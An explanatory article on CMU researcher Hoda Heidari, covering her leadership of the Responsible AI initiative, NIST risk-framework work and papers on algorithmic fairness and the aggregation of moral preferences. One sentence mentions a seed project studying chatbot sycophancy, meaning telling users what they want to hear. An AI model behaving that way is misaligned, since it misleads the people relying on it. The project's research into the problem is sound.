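# Hoda Heidari's research and role in Carnegie Mellon's Responsible AI initiative

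## What was Hoda Heidari's role in Carnegie Mellon's Responsible AI initiative?

Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), helped found the university's Responsible AI initiative in 2022 and was one of its three faculty leads until 2025. The initiative funds research projects, brings experts together and advises policymakers. Her research on the ethical and social effects of artificial intelligence covers the fairness of automated decisions, the say that affected people should have in designing them, and the testing of generative AI.

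Heidari is an assistant professor. Her chair, in ethics and computational technologies, is named after K&L Gates, the law firm whose gift funds it. She belongs to both the Institute for Software, Systems, and Society and the Machine Learning Department. West Virginia University's 2026 biography, *Hoda Heidari*, and CMU's own profile both still list her as an assistant professor, so there is no sign of a promotion by late 2026.

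Heidari grew up in Iran and studied computer engineering. At the University of Pennsylvania, she worked with the computer scientist Michael Kearns on a doctoral thesis about using algorithms to design markets under social constraints. She joined CMU in autumn 2020 after postdoctoral positions at ETH Zurich and Cornell, according to a profile in the 2022 *Building Accessibility* issue of The Link, the magazine of CMU's School of Computer Science.

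### The founding of the initiative

In 2021 Heidari won a Fairness in AI research grant, funded by the National Science Foundation and Amazon, for a project on fair outcomes in education, criminal justice, and health and human services. Two other CMU faculty members also won grants, and according to the magazine The Link, conversations among the three led to the initiative. The magazine names only Heidari among the winners, so they may not be the same three people who went on to lead the initiative.

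CMU announced the programme on 1 April 2022, according to *Hoda Heidari*, a profile in the ExpertFile directory. It is based at the Block Center for Technology and Society, which the university founded in 2019 with a gift from the technology executive Keith Block and his wife, Suzanne Kelley. The School of Computer Science supports it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI Initiative at CMU* lists four aims: turning research into policy and social benefit, working with local communities, training students and staff, and building AI methods and tools with outside partners. The initiative was also to evolve partly according to what government, industry, non-profit and community partners wanted, so the faculty leads were not meant to set the agenda alone.

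Each of the three worked in a different area. Jodi Forlizzi, a professor of human-computer interaction, was studying how automation affects hotel and hospitality workers. Rayid Ghani, who holds a joint post in machine learning and public policy, builds AI systems with government agencies and non-profits. Heidari was leading a team that tried to turn the fairness goals of public policy into quantities a computer can calculate, at every stage from collecting data to using the finished system. CMU's pages present the three as equals and don't list separate duties, so it is hard to credit any one of them with a particular decision.

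A nine-member advisory council sat below them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Leadership Team* lists it under the heading "Advisory Council and Interim Leadership". Seven came from CMU's seven schools and colleges: the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, the physicist Rupert Croft, the statistician Amelia Haviland, Kristin Hughes of the College of Fine Arts, the business ethicist Tae Wan Kim, the philosopher Alex John London and the engineer Conrad Tucker. The other two were Carol Smith, of the university's Software Engineering Institute, and Molly Wright Steenson, a vice provost.

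The public launch was an hour-long panel with speakers from the White House, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the software company Salesforce and CMU. Ghani, who moderated, said the programme was centred on people and communities and was "not about developing AI for the sake of AI", Technical.ly reported. Heidari said developers had begun to ask affected communities for their views, but that these exercises were "limited in scope" because the developers had often built no relationship with those communities.

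### The K&L Gates Initiative

Heidari also helps to lead a second CMU programme, the K&L Gates Initiative, which is easy to confuse with the Responsible AI initiative. It is supported by $10 million that the law firm K&L Gates gave the university in 2016 for work on ethics and computational technologies. The money also endowed professorships for Heidari and London, who run the programme together, and the university honoured them both at a ceremony in November 2023. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet Our Team of Experts and Honorees*, the programme gives fellowships to doctoral students and a $5,000 prize to a graduating undergraduate. It also holds a conference with the law firm, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Experts Tackle Generative AI Ethics and Governance at 2025 K&L Gates-CMU Conference*. The conference first took place in 2018, four years before the Responsible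 AI initiative existed.

The two programmes have separate funding and leadership, but they share people and events. London sat on the Responsible AI advisory council and is chief ethicist at the Block Center. CMU has not always credited both programmes for shared events. In February 2024, the Block Center and the K&L Gates Initiative hosted a workshop on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. CMU's *CMU Supports NIST Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* names both hosts, but seven months later, in a list of its AI credentials, the university credited the red-teaming work to the Block Center alone. The news items on the Block Center's *Responsible AI* page also include a Washington meeting on evaluating generative AI that the K&L Gates Initiative sponsored. Heidari's presence at an event is therefore weak evidence that the Responsible AI initiative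 organised it.

### The 2023 workshop with NIST

In July 2023, the Block Center's Responsible AI initiative hosted a workshop with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes voluntary standards and guidance on AI. Six months earlier, NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems.

The framework has four parts, which NIST calls functions. "Govern" covers the standing policies and practices that apply throughout a system's development. Under "Map", an organisation describes the setting in which the system will work and lists its possible risks and benefits. Under "Measure", it gathers numerical and other evidence on how serious those risks are, and under "Manage", it decides which ones to deal with first and how. The framework is voluntary and general enough to apply to a bank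 or a homeless shelter, so each organisation that uses it must work out what the functions mean in its own case.

Heidari, Ghani and Forlizzi helped organise the two-day workshop on that problem. The first day was spent on a round table about how different sectors could use the framework. That November, Heidari and five colleagues, including Forlizzi and Ghani, wrote up the results in the Block Center white paper *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*, which lists its authors alphabetically.

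One case came from Allegheny County, which surrounds Pittsburgh. The county had 800 beds for a homeless population of close to a thousand, and its Department of Human Services used data and AI tools to help allocate them. The department's older model relied on what people reported about themselves and on a data system that staff found hard to use. In 2020 the department began a new approach that included outside fairness reviews of the model, regular monitoring, and continued staff involvement in its operation. The white paper presents these checks as an example of the Govern function.

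Some hotels had begun to use software to plan housekeepers' daily assignments around guests' wishes, such as an afternoon cleaning or an early departure. The software did not always account for the housekeepers' safety, and it ignored their experience and seniority, which a human supervisor would have respected. The gain in efficiency came partly from shifting the burden onto the housekeepers. In banking, the problem was how to estimate the creditworthiness of the millions of Americans who have little access to banks or credit, when their data are poor or missing.

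The most telling case comes from city planning, where cities had adopted tools that monitor road conditions and help staff decide which roads to repair first. Employees noticed that one such tool tended to favour streets in the wealthiest neighbourhoods, and its developers refused to share the code. The paper argues that using the framework during development can identify such risks, but it reports no attempt to apply the framework to this tool or to the hotel and banking systems. The cases therefore illustrate where the framework might help without testing whether it does. The road example also suggests that a city without access to the code can compare a tool's recommendations across neighbourhoods, as the employees evidently did, but will struggle to find the cause of a disparity or correct it.

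Four themes came out of the two days:

- **Evaluation in context.** Developers should judge an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, and should ask those it affects for their views while they are still designing it.
- **Public procurement.** Governments buy many AI products ready-made and cannot inspect them, so they should write risk-management requirements into their contracts. The authors point to the vetting process of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, as a possible model.
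- **Wider engagement.** People who do not think of themselves as technical need other ways to take part. Participants showed role-playing exercises, comic-strip storyboards and a card exercise for discussing values.
- **Education.** Workers at every level need practical training, and the field needs to clear up its own confusing vocabulary.

Procurement bears most directly on the road-repair case: the time to demand access to a vendor's system is before the city signs the contract.

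### From seed money to AIMSEC

The Block Center promised to fund CMU teams pursuing ideas from the workshop. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk*, Heidari explained that the grants would support research on particular uses of AI that applied the NIST framework to risks such as bias, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. She said the aim was that faculty research "gets translated into positive impact in policy and practice of AI", and that partnerships outside the university would close the gap between researchers and the people who needed the results.

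The projects in the Block Center's *Seed Funding* list closely follow the workshop's themes. Ghani proposed toolkits that would build the framework's risk checks into the ordinary steps of developing a model for public policy. Forlizzi's team planned methods for thinking through a product's risks while it is still an idea. Ken Holstein, who also works on how people and AI systems interact, wanted communities to design and curate the datasets that evaluators use to test AI systems, and Norman Sadeh planned to adapt techniques from privacy engineering. All four projects cite the framework by name. Heidari's does not, but it takes up the procurement theme by studying how American cities buy AI.

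All three faculty leads thus appear on the list of grant holders. This is common enough in a university seed fund, where the people who know a subject best both run the programme and do the research. The initiative's projects overlap with Heidari's interests partly because she is one of the grant holders.

On 24 September 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that NIST would give CMU a much larger sum, $6 million, to set up the AI Measurement Science and Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC). The centre is based at Heinz College, CMU's school of public policy and information systems. It develops ways to test and evaluate AI systems, tries them out with partners in fields such as human services, education and finance, and turns the results into tools and procedures that others can use. Ramayya Krishnan, then faculty director of the Block Center, became the centre's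 research lead.

The Block Center said AIMSEC followed a longstanding collaboration with NIST, and cited its work on the framework and on red-teaming. Carnegie Mellon University listed the Block Center first among the groups it expected to coordinate with AIMSEC. AIMSEC's own timeline goes back to the 2023 workshop, more than a year before the centre existed. But the award came through an established NIST grant programme, and CMU had other strengths, including two groups at its Software Engineering Institute that work on the trustworthiness and security of AI. The workshop and the seed projects helped to build the relationship with NIST, but these accounts don't show whether they were decisive in winning the award.

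Heidari is a senior researcher in AIMSEC. The Block Center named her among the faculty guiding AIMSEC, and AIMSEC's *Measuring & Managing AI Risk* presents her as an expert on red-teaming, risk assessment and the evaluation of AI systems. AIMSEC's *Publications* includes a July 2025 report on what testers of generative AI can learn from cybersecurity, with Sinha as first author and Heidari as one of six co-authors.

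### The end of the role, and the initiative in 2026

Sources disagree on whether Heidari still co-leads the initiative. Carnegie Mellon called her a co-lead in its reports of the 2023 workshop and of the ceremony that November. infoDOCKET's *Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) Launches New Initiative for Human Centered AI* (2024) also called her a co-lead in July 2024, when she was about to help the university's open-source office draw up a framework for openness in AI. The biography from West Virginia University says she was co-founder and co-lead "until 2025", but Carnegie Mellon University's *Hoda Heidari* and the page of the same name from CMIST, the university's institute for strategy and technology, both describe her role in the present tense.

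The 2025 date is more credible because a web page can describe a role for years after it ends, but nobody writes "until 2025" about a role that continues. The biography is also partly in the first person ("I co-chair"), which suggests that Heidari wrote or supplied the text.

The biography gives no reason for why she stopped, and none is publicly known. The Block Center also changed directors that year. Krishnan stepped down in July 2025 after more than five years, and Kirsten Martin, dean of the Heinz College, became interim director. It is unclear whether the two events are connected, because Carnegie Mellon University did not mention Heidari when it announced the change, and the month her role ended is unknown. She did not leave such work altogether, since the same biography lists her as a current co-chair of the K&L Gates Initiative.

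In 2026 Martin was still interim director, according to the Block Center's *Kirsten Martin* page, and Ghani still listed himself as co-lead of the Responsible AI initiative. The Block Center now presents responsible AI as an initiative and as one of its two focus areas, alongside the future of work. Its seed fund covers both areas.

The Block Center's *Block Announces 2026-2027 Seed Fund Projects and Fellows* describes six projects, which have moved somewhat away from the NIST framework. One team will run experiments with about 1,500 people on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Another will study AI "delegates" that act and communicate on a person's behalf, and a third will work with Pennsylvania residents on rules for data centres and the energy systems that serve them. The rest concern AI advice on managers' ethical choices, planning health care outside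 hospitals, and ways to measure who contributed what when people and AI systems work together. Heidari is not a fellow on any of the six, but she collaborated on an earlier seed project, led by Lorrie Cranor, to design safety labels for generative AI applications.

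## When is an algorithm's decision unfair?

Heidari worked on algorithmic fairness for several years before the Responsible AI initiative existed. Her early papers mostly concern decisions in which a program predicts one of two labels for each person and someone acts on the prediction. For example, a bank decides whether to lend, or a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. By convention, 1 is the label a person would want and 0 is the other. A false positive is someone who gets a 1 but whose true label is 0, such as a borrower who receives a loan and defaults. A false negative is someone who gets a 0 but whose true label is 1, such as a reliable borrower whom the bank turns away.

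### Unfairness as inequality

By 2018 researchers had proposed many conditions for a fair program, most of which compared approval rates or error rates across groups. Such a condition gives a yes or a no. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, wanted to know which of two unfair programs is worse. They turned to economics, where inequality indices summarise how unevenly a population shares its income. In place of income they put the benefit each person receives from a prediction:

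b = ŷ − y + 1

Here ŷ is the prediction and y the true label. A correct prediction gives a benefit of 1, a false positive 2 and a false negative 0. The benefits of all n people then go into the generalized entropy index:

GE(α) = [1 / (nα(α − 1))] × Σ[(b/μ)^α − 1]

Here μ is the mean benefit, and α is a constant, other than 0 or 1, that sets how heavily the index weights large benefits. The index is zero when everyone benefits equally, falls when benefit passes from a better-off person to a worse-off one, and does not depend on who receives which benefit.

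Take four people with true labels 1, 0, 1, 0, and set α to 2, as Speicher and colleagues did in their experiments. If the program predicts 1, 0, 0, 1, the benefits are 1, 1, 0, 2 and their mean is 1. The sum is 0 + 0 − 1 + 3 = 2, and dividing by 8 gives 0.25. Two cruder programs make just as many errors:

| Predictions | Benefits | Mean benefit | Errors | GE(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
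| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.056 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

These programs are equally accurate, but their index values differ because the index depends on which errors a program makes. A false negative leaves someone with nothing while others have something. Approving everyone leaves nobody below 1 and raises the mean, so it is the least unequal of the three policies by this measure. The result extends beyond this four-person example. In an appendix, Speicher and colleagues consider a population whose members all look the same to the program and fewer than half of whom have a true label of 1. The index is then lowest when everyone gets a 1, however inaccurate that makes the program.

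For pretrial release, that would mean freeing every defendant. The formula counts only the benefit to the person judged, so it leaves out harm to victims of later crimes or, in lending, the bank's losses. A different benefit function could include these, but someone would have to choose it. The formula also treats the true label as what a person deserves, so if police records miss some people's offences and not others', the measure will contain the same error.

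The index also splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. The between-group part is calculated by replacing each person's benefit with their group's average and recomputing the index. If the first two people in the first program above form one group and the last two form another, both groups have an average benefit of 1. Inequality between them is therefore zero, and the whole 0.25 comes from the second group, where one person got 0 and the other got 2. A test that compared only the averages would not detect this inequality. If the first and third people form one group and the second and fourth form the other, the averages are 0.5 and 1.5, and half of the inequality is between the groups.

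Speicher and colleagues examined the split in a dataset of 5,786 criminal defendants, using race and gender to define the groups. As they varied the cut-off for a favourable prediction from a standard statistical model, total inequality peaked near 0.6, but the part between groups never exceeded about 0.01. They also applied an existing method for equalising false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As they applied it more strictly, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total inequality also rose over part of the range.

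These results show that a repair aimed at groups can make things worse for individuals, but they don't show that differences between groups are trivial. A few large groups will nearly always account for little of the variation among thousands of people, and the law may still forbid a small gap between racial groups.

### What each fairness test assumes

Both the inequality index and the older yes-or-no tests depend on assumptions about what people deserve, though in the older tests these are rarely stated. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) tried to make these assumptions explicit by connecting the tests to theories of equality of opportunity.

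Those theories divide the influences on a person's life into circumstance and effort. Circumstance is whatever should not affect how people fare, such as race or the family they were born into, while effort is everything that can justify differences in how they fare. "Effort" is a term from economics, used loosely here, and can include talent and ambition as well as hard work.

The theories differ over how much equality they require. A libertarian version lets a company use any information it legitimately holds, including race. A formal version forbids the direct use of race or gender but accepts whatever earlier disadvantages have done to people's qualifications. Substantive versions also require fair access to the qualifications themselves, and the paper concentrates on two of these:

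- **Rawlsian**, after the philosopher John Rawls. People with the same effort should have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances.
- **Luck egalitarian**, in the form given by the economist John Roemer. Circumstances can affect effort itself, so the comparison should use a person's rank among people from the same circumstances.

Suppose years of education count as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the Rawlsian view, Alice and Bob should have equal job prospects. On Roemer's view, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among people of their gender.

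To apply this to a prediction, Heidari and colleagues compare what a person actually gets, a, with what the person should get based on effort alone, d. The difference, u = a − d, is the advantage or disadvantage caused by the program's errors. A program is fair in the Rawlsian sense if people with the same d have the same distribution of u, regardless of their group. Different choices of a and d produce different tests of fairness.

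| Fairness test | What must be equal across groups | What people deserve (d) | What people get (a) | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of people predicted 1 | The same for everyone | The prediction | Rawlsian |
| Equality of odds | False positive and false negative rates | The true label | The prediction | Rawlsian |
| Equality of accuracy | Share of wrong predictions | The same for everyone | The squared error | Rawlsian |
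| Predictive value parity | How often each prediction proves right | The prediction | The true label | Luck egalitarian |

Equality of odds follows when d is the true label y and a is the prediction ŷ, so that u = ŷ − y. Among people with the same true label, u varies only with the prediction. Giving every group the same distribution of u within each true label, 0 or 1, therefore means giving every group the same error rate within that label. Anyone who uses this test assumes that all people with the same true label are equally deserving, which is doubtful where the labels reflect past injustice.

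Statistical parity follows from the assumption that everyone is equally deserving. There are then no differences in desert to control for, so only each group's share of favourable predictions matters. Equality of accuracy counts all errors alike, so it has the odder consequence of treating an employee whose predicted salary is too high as no better off than one whose predicted salary is too low.

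Predictive value parity treats the prediction as the measure of what someone deserves. Drunk driving laws similarly punish drivers for the risk they create, although only some of them crash. Since the prediction depends on the program, this test cannot be Rawlsian, so Heidari and colleagues derive it from Roemer's theory. This derivation is looser than the others because it treats the two possible predictions as the only two ranks. If half of one group and a fifth of another receive a 1, people at the same percentile of their groups can have different predictions.

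The framework also offers a way to think about a well-known conflict between two fairness tests, equality of odds and predictive value parity. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only 20 of 100 in group B. A program approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups, so it satisfies equality of odds. In group A, it approves 40 applicants who would repay and 10 who would not, so 80% of approved applicants repay. In group B, it approves 16 of each, so only half repay. Because these repayment rates differ, the program fails predictive value parity. Apart from special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with equal repayment rates, no program can satisfy both tests.

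Heidari and colleagues reply that there is rarely a reason to want both tests met, because one bases what a person deserves on the true label and the other bases it on the prediction. This makes the conflict easier to understand, but a lender must still choose between the tests, and people who disagree about what makes someone deserving will disagree about which to choose.

The same paper proposes its own measure, the average welfare of the worst-off group. In a trial on data from 1,994 American communities, a method that equalised errors left the disadvantaged group much worse off than one that maximised this measure. The researchers invented the welfare formulas for illustration, so the trial shows that the wrong fairness test could do serious harm, but not how often it does.

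### Can effort be separated from circumstance?

All of this assumes that someone can sort a person's characteristics into effort and circumstance. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) argues that nobody can. Its example is a child born into a circus family who has a talent for acrobatics and practises hard. The family notices and helps, and the child practises harder still. By adulthood, no part of the acrobat's skill comes from effort alone or luck alone. The same must be true of most things an employer or lender looks at, such as a degree or a credit history.

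Roemer's ranking is a partial answer. It would compare the acrobat with other circus children, so growing up in a circus would no longer count as an achievement. But some circus children have more encouraging parents than others, and the ranking would count that luck as effort. Finer categories would remove some of the error but would leave fewer people to compare in each one.

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* itself limits the objection, arguing that separating the two influences is clearly necessary only when circumstances open or close a broad range of desirable positions. Wealth, for example, helps with nearly all careers, while a childhood in the circus helps with few. A regulator might therefore address only the few circumstances with such wide effects.

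Heidari's later work made effort less central. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) restates the theory with "desert" in place of effort. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (2024), Loi, Herlitz and Heidari go further and leave open what justifies unequal outcomes. Their principle is that people who are equal in the features that justify inequality should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their socially salient but morally arbitrary traits. A hospital that allocates beds by need can apply the principle without asking whether patients brought their illness on themselves.

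This answers the objection for decisions based on need or rights. The problem remains for jobs and loans, which are usually awarded on merit. Heidari and colleagues never claimed to solve it. Their 2018 paper takes the division as given and leaves it to the people affected and to experts in the field. A bank can use the mathematics to find out what it is assuming when it adopts a test, but not whether the assumption is right.

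### Which definition do lay people use?

If experts cannot settle which test is right, one option is to ask the public. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One hundred considered programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and another hundred considered programs that predict skin cancer.

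Each participant answered up to 20 questions. Each question showed the race, gender and true label of ten imaginary people, along with the predictions two equally accurate programs had made about them. The participant chose the program that seemed more discriminatory and explained why. The researchers compared the answers with four definitions of fairness: demographic parity (also called statistical parity), equal error rates, equal false negative rates, and equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong). To learn as much as possible from so few questions, software picked each one from 9,262 candidates based on the earlier answers.

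Demographic parity fitted the answers of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other definition fitted more than 4%, and the rest matched none of the four with enough confidence. The researchers had wrongly predicted that most people would care about false positives and false negatives in the crime scenario and about equal accuracy in the cancer scenario.

Participants' answers may have matched demographic parity because it is the easiest definition to check, since it doesn't require looking at the true labels. One participant objected that a program "expected only black females to reoffend", which is a complaint about the predictions alone. To test this explanation, the researchers gave 20 people a version that calculated the group differences for them. Demographic parity still matched 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only 9 in the cancer scenario.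 Srivastava and colleagues describe both results as majorities, although 9 out of 20 is less than half. When they removed demographic parity from the list and added other definitions, about half the participants fitted none of them.

The crime result is therefore the stronger of the two, but even there, participants had nothing at stake and were younger and far more liberal than Americans overall. It is also unclear how far their answers reflect a moral theory. In the framework above, demographic parity implies that everyone deserves the same prediction, which would be a strange thing to believe about a cancer test when shown who has cancer. Participants may just have been looking for the most visible difference between groups.

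Answers to a separate survey question suggest that people do care about accuracy when errors are serious. Participants chose among three programs. The most accurate was 94% accurate overall but ten percentage points less accurate for women than for men, while the least accurate was 86% accurate for both. Participants gave accuracy more weight when the program predicted cancer rather than flu, and when its prediction affected jail time rather than bail.

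*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) raises a more basic difficulty with studies of this kind. Researchers call them descriptive but implicitly treat people as good judges of what is fair. Srivastava and colleagues do say that the most appropriate definition is the one that reflects people's own idea of fairness. A majority can be wrong about fairness, so that claim needs a separate argument, which an experiment cannot supply. The results are better evidence of which programs the public would object to than of which programs are unfair.

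### From one formula to the whole system

The work described so far examines whether a finished program's predictions are fair. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) instead examines the "pipeline", the whole series of decisions behind a system: whether to build it at all, what it should predict, which data to collect and how to clean them, which model to train, how to test it, and how staff will use the result. Heidari and Rayid Ghani, the initiative's co-lead, were two of the paper's six authors.

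The choice of what to predict can do more damage than any later step. In one case the authors discuss, a health-care program was meant to find the sickest patients and recommend them for extra care, but it predicted the cost of their treatment. The relationship between cost and sickness differed between Black and white patients, so predicting cost added to racial disparities in care. A fairness test that took cost as the true label could miss the problem entirely. Smaller decisions also matter. Two ways of filling in missing data in medical records can produce models with nearly the same overall accuracy but different disparities between groups.

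Developers usually address unfairness by picking a fairness test and adjusting the model until it passes. Black and colleagues argue that they should instead look for the cause of a disparity, change the decision responsible and test again. This approach may also be easier to defend in law, because it may require data on race only to compare finished models. Many standard repairs use race to alter the model's behaviour, which can itself break anti-discrimination rules.

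Black and colleagues' main case is the lender Upstart. Starting in 2020, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examined Upstart's model and found a legally relevant difference in how often it selected Black and white applicants. The investigators rejected the standard repairs, apparently for the legal reason just given, and tried one combination of input features after another. They found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its own model. Black and colleagues think that tools for tracing a disparity to its source might have found a better model sooner. This is plausible, but nobody has rerun the search to test it.

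Knowing about the pipeline is not enough to diagnose a fault in it. In a graduate class, 37 students who had all studied machine learning heard a 45-minute lecture on the subject, with examples, and then had 30 minutes to analyse a case in small teams, which many struggled to do. A team working on child welfare blamed harm to Black families on a form that offered only three racial categories, though it is hard to see how the form could have caused that harm. Others blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data. The exercise had no comparison group and allowed little time, so it shows that the task is hard for beginners but provides little evidence of how experienced developers would do.

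They would have found little help in the research literature. The authors collected about 1,000 papers on fairness, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found that around 300 dealt with a particular stage of the pipeline. Most of these were about training the model. Very few were about deciding whether to build a system, and none offered a way to correct biases that enter when people work alongside one. The authors turned the survey into a public wiki and drafted "pipeline cards", forms on which developers record and question their choices at each stage. In 2023 they were still testing the cards with students and practitioners.

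### When there is no correct answer

Most of the measures above rely on a true label, such as whether a loan applicant repaid or defaulted. A story that generative AI writes about a janitor has no such label, so neither the benefit formula nor an error rate applies. It is also less clear who gains or loses from the output, and the same system may write fiction for one user and answer medical questions for another.

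Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, argue that researchers have responded by producing benchmarks too quickly. In their view, the designer of a benchmark tends to go straight from a broad concern, such as stereotyping, to a score, without defining what the score should capture. They propose to fill the gap with the principle of fair equality of chances. Before measuring anything, a designer should answer three questions:

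- What harm or benefit does the output cause, and how much of it is enough to matter?
- Which features are morally arbitrary, so that they should make no difference?
- Which features are "morally decisive", so that they can justify different treatment?

A system is then fair if people with the same decisive features face the same distribution of harm and benefit, regardless of their arbitrary features. This definition replaces "effort" in the 2018 paper with a broader category that includes needs and rights, and it no longer uses the true label.

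Truong and colleagues use the questions to examine three existing measures of stereotyping. The first compares a model's descriptions of, say, a Black woman and a white woman, and identifies words that mark one group as different from a supposed norm. The second changes one detail in a prompt, such as a person's occupation, and compares how positive the resulting sentences are. The third scores a text with a dictionary of words that psychologists have rated for emotional content.

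All three are presented as measures of stereotyping, but their scores have no common scale, and none specifies how bad a score must be before someone should act. They also rest on the assumption that no feature is morally decisive and every group should get the same treatment. That assumption is questionable for occupations. A gloomier story about a janitor than about an office worker may reflect a stereotype, or the janitor's lower pay and longer hours. A measure that cannot distinguish the two will sometimes indicate unfairness where there is none, and a developer who corrects for this supposed unfairness could make the system less truthful.

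The proposal remains untested. Truong and colleagues applied it on paper to measures that other people had designed, but they did not build a new benchmark from it, run one on a model, or check whether the scores would match harms that users experience. They leave that validation to future work. Their analysis shows that the questions can expose hidden assumptions in a benchmark, but not that a benchmark designed around the questions would be more accurate.

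The circus problem also arises here in another form. Truong and colleagues say that a feature cannot be both arbitrary and decisive, but they admit that arbitrary features are often correlated with decisive ones. Poorer people are less likely to pay for a subscription, for example, so a company that gives subscribers better answers might disadvantage them, even though the policy seems fair. Truong and colleagues suggest either weakening the correlation or setting a threshold for when a feature may count as decisive, and they want the affected communities to help make such judgments.

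## Who should have a say in how AI systems decide?

When experts disagree about what an AI system should do, its developers can ask the public and build the answers into the system. Researchers call this preference elicitation when the questions are structured, usually as a long series of choices between two options. It is one method of participatory machine learning, which aims to give the people a system affects a say in how it works or what it is for. Its appeal is partly democratic, because people help set rules they will have to live under, and partly practical, because a computer can learn far more easily from thousands of simple choices than from the discussion at a town meeting.

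The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In one case, the car could either hit a barrier, killing several young passengers, or run over two elderly pedestrians. Other researchers later proposed a way to combine such answers into a single rule for the car.

### What averaging does to a minority

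In that proposal, each person has a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of deaths or whether the victims are pedestrians. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding the results gives each outcome a score, and the person prefers the higher-scoring outcome. To combine everyone's views, the researchers average the lists, and the car uses the averaged weights to choose.

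Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how this rule treats people who disagree with the majority. They imagined a population with a majority group, A, and a minority group, D, whose share of the population is α. Everyone within a group has the same weights. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so an arrow of length 1 can represent each group's view, θ. The combined view points in the direction of

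αθ_D + (1 − α)θ_A

The angle between two groups' arrows shows how much the groups disagree. If the possible outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, groups whose arrows are 90° apart disagree on half of all choices, and groups whose arrows are 180° apart disagree on every choice. The fraction of disputed choices that go the minority's way is the angle between the combined arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

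Suppose the minority is 30% of the population and the groups' views are 90° apart. The combined arrow then lies about 23° from the majority's, so the minority wins 23/90 of the disputes, or about 26%. The same formula gives these results at other angles:

| Angle between the groups' views | Share of all choices in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
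| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it does worst when it disagrees most, because opposing weights cancel out when averaged. If the two views were exactly opposite, averaging would shrink the majority's weights without changing their direction, so the minority would win nothing.

All of this assumes that people answer honestly, but the majority can do better by exaggerating. In the 90° example, it can report a view about 25° further from the minority's than its real one. The average then falls on the majority's true view, and the minority wins no disputes. The minority can't do better by changing its answer, because its honest answer already pulls the average as far as it can. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning a pair of fixed answers that neither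 group would want to change. When the groups are close in size and strongly opposed, such an equilibrium may not exist.

The result for honest answers is more worrying in practice. To exaggerate by the right amount, people would need to know the size of each group and the direction of the average, and one person among millions would have little reason to bother. The paper is a mathematical analysis, so it provides no evidence that Moral Machine participants exaggerated their answers. Whether the honest result is unfair depends on the comparison. Averaging gives this minority less than a proportional share but more than a simple majority vote on each dispute, which would give it nothing.

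Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to lie in this model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using their weights gives the minority exactly 30% on average and gives nobody a reason to lie, but every car could end up following one stranger's moral views. Feffer and colleagues conclude that no voting rule can settle a real conflict of values by itself, and that people also need ways to debate and reconcile their views.

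### People change their answers

Even a perfect method of combining people's answers depends on those answers being reliable. Most surveys of this kind, including the earlier experiment on lay views of fairness, question each person only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would give the same answers when asked again. Heidari was one of the seven authors, most of them at Duke University.

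The researchers asked people recruited online to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, so the first study analysed data from 19 of the 30 people recruited, and the second from 52 of 82.

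In the second study, people almost never changed their minds about the three easy pairs, but they departed from their usual choice 12–14% of the time on the three difficult ones. In one difficult pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain twenty years, had no elderly dependents and had waited three. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

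Carelessness does not seem to explain this inconsistency. People took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice. For the pair just described, those answers took about 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 for the usual choice. People were also less consistent when their other answers suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally. Some may have been indifferent, in which case choosing different patients on different days would not be a contradiction.

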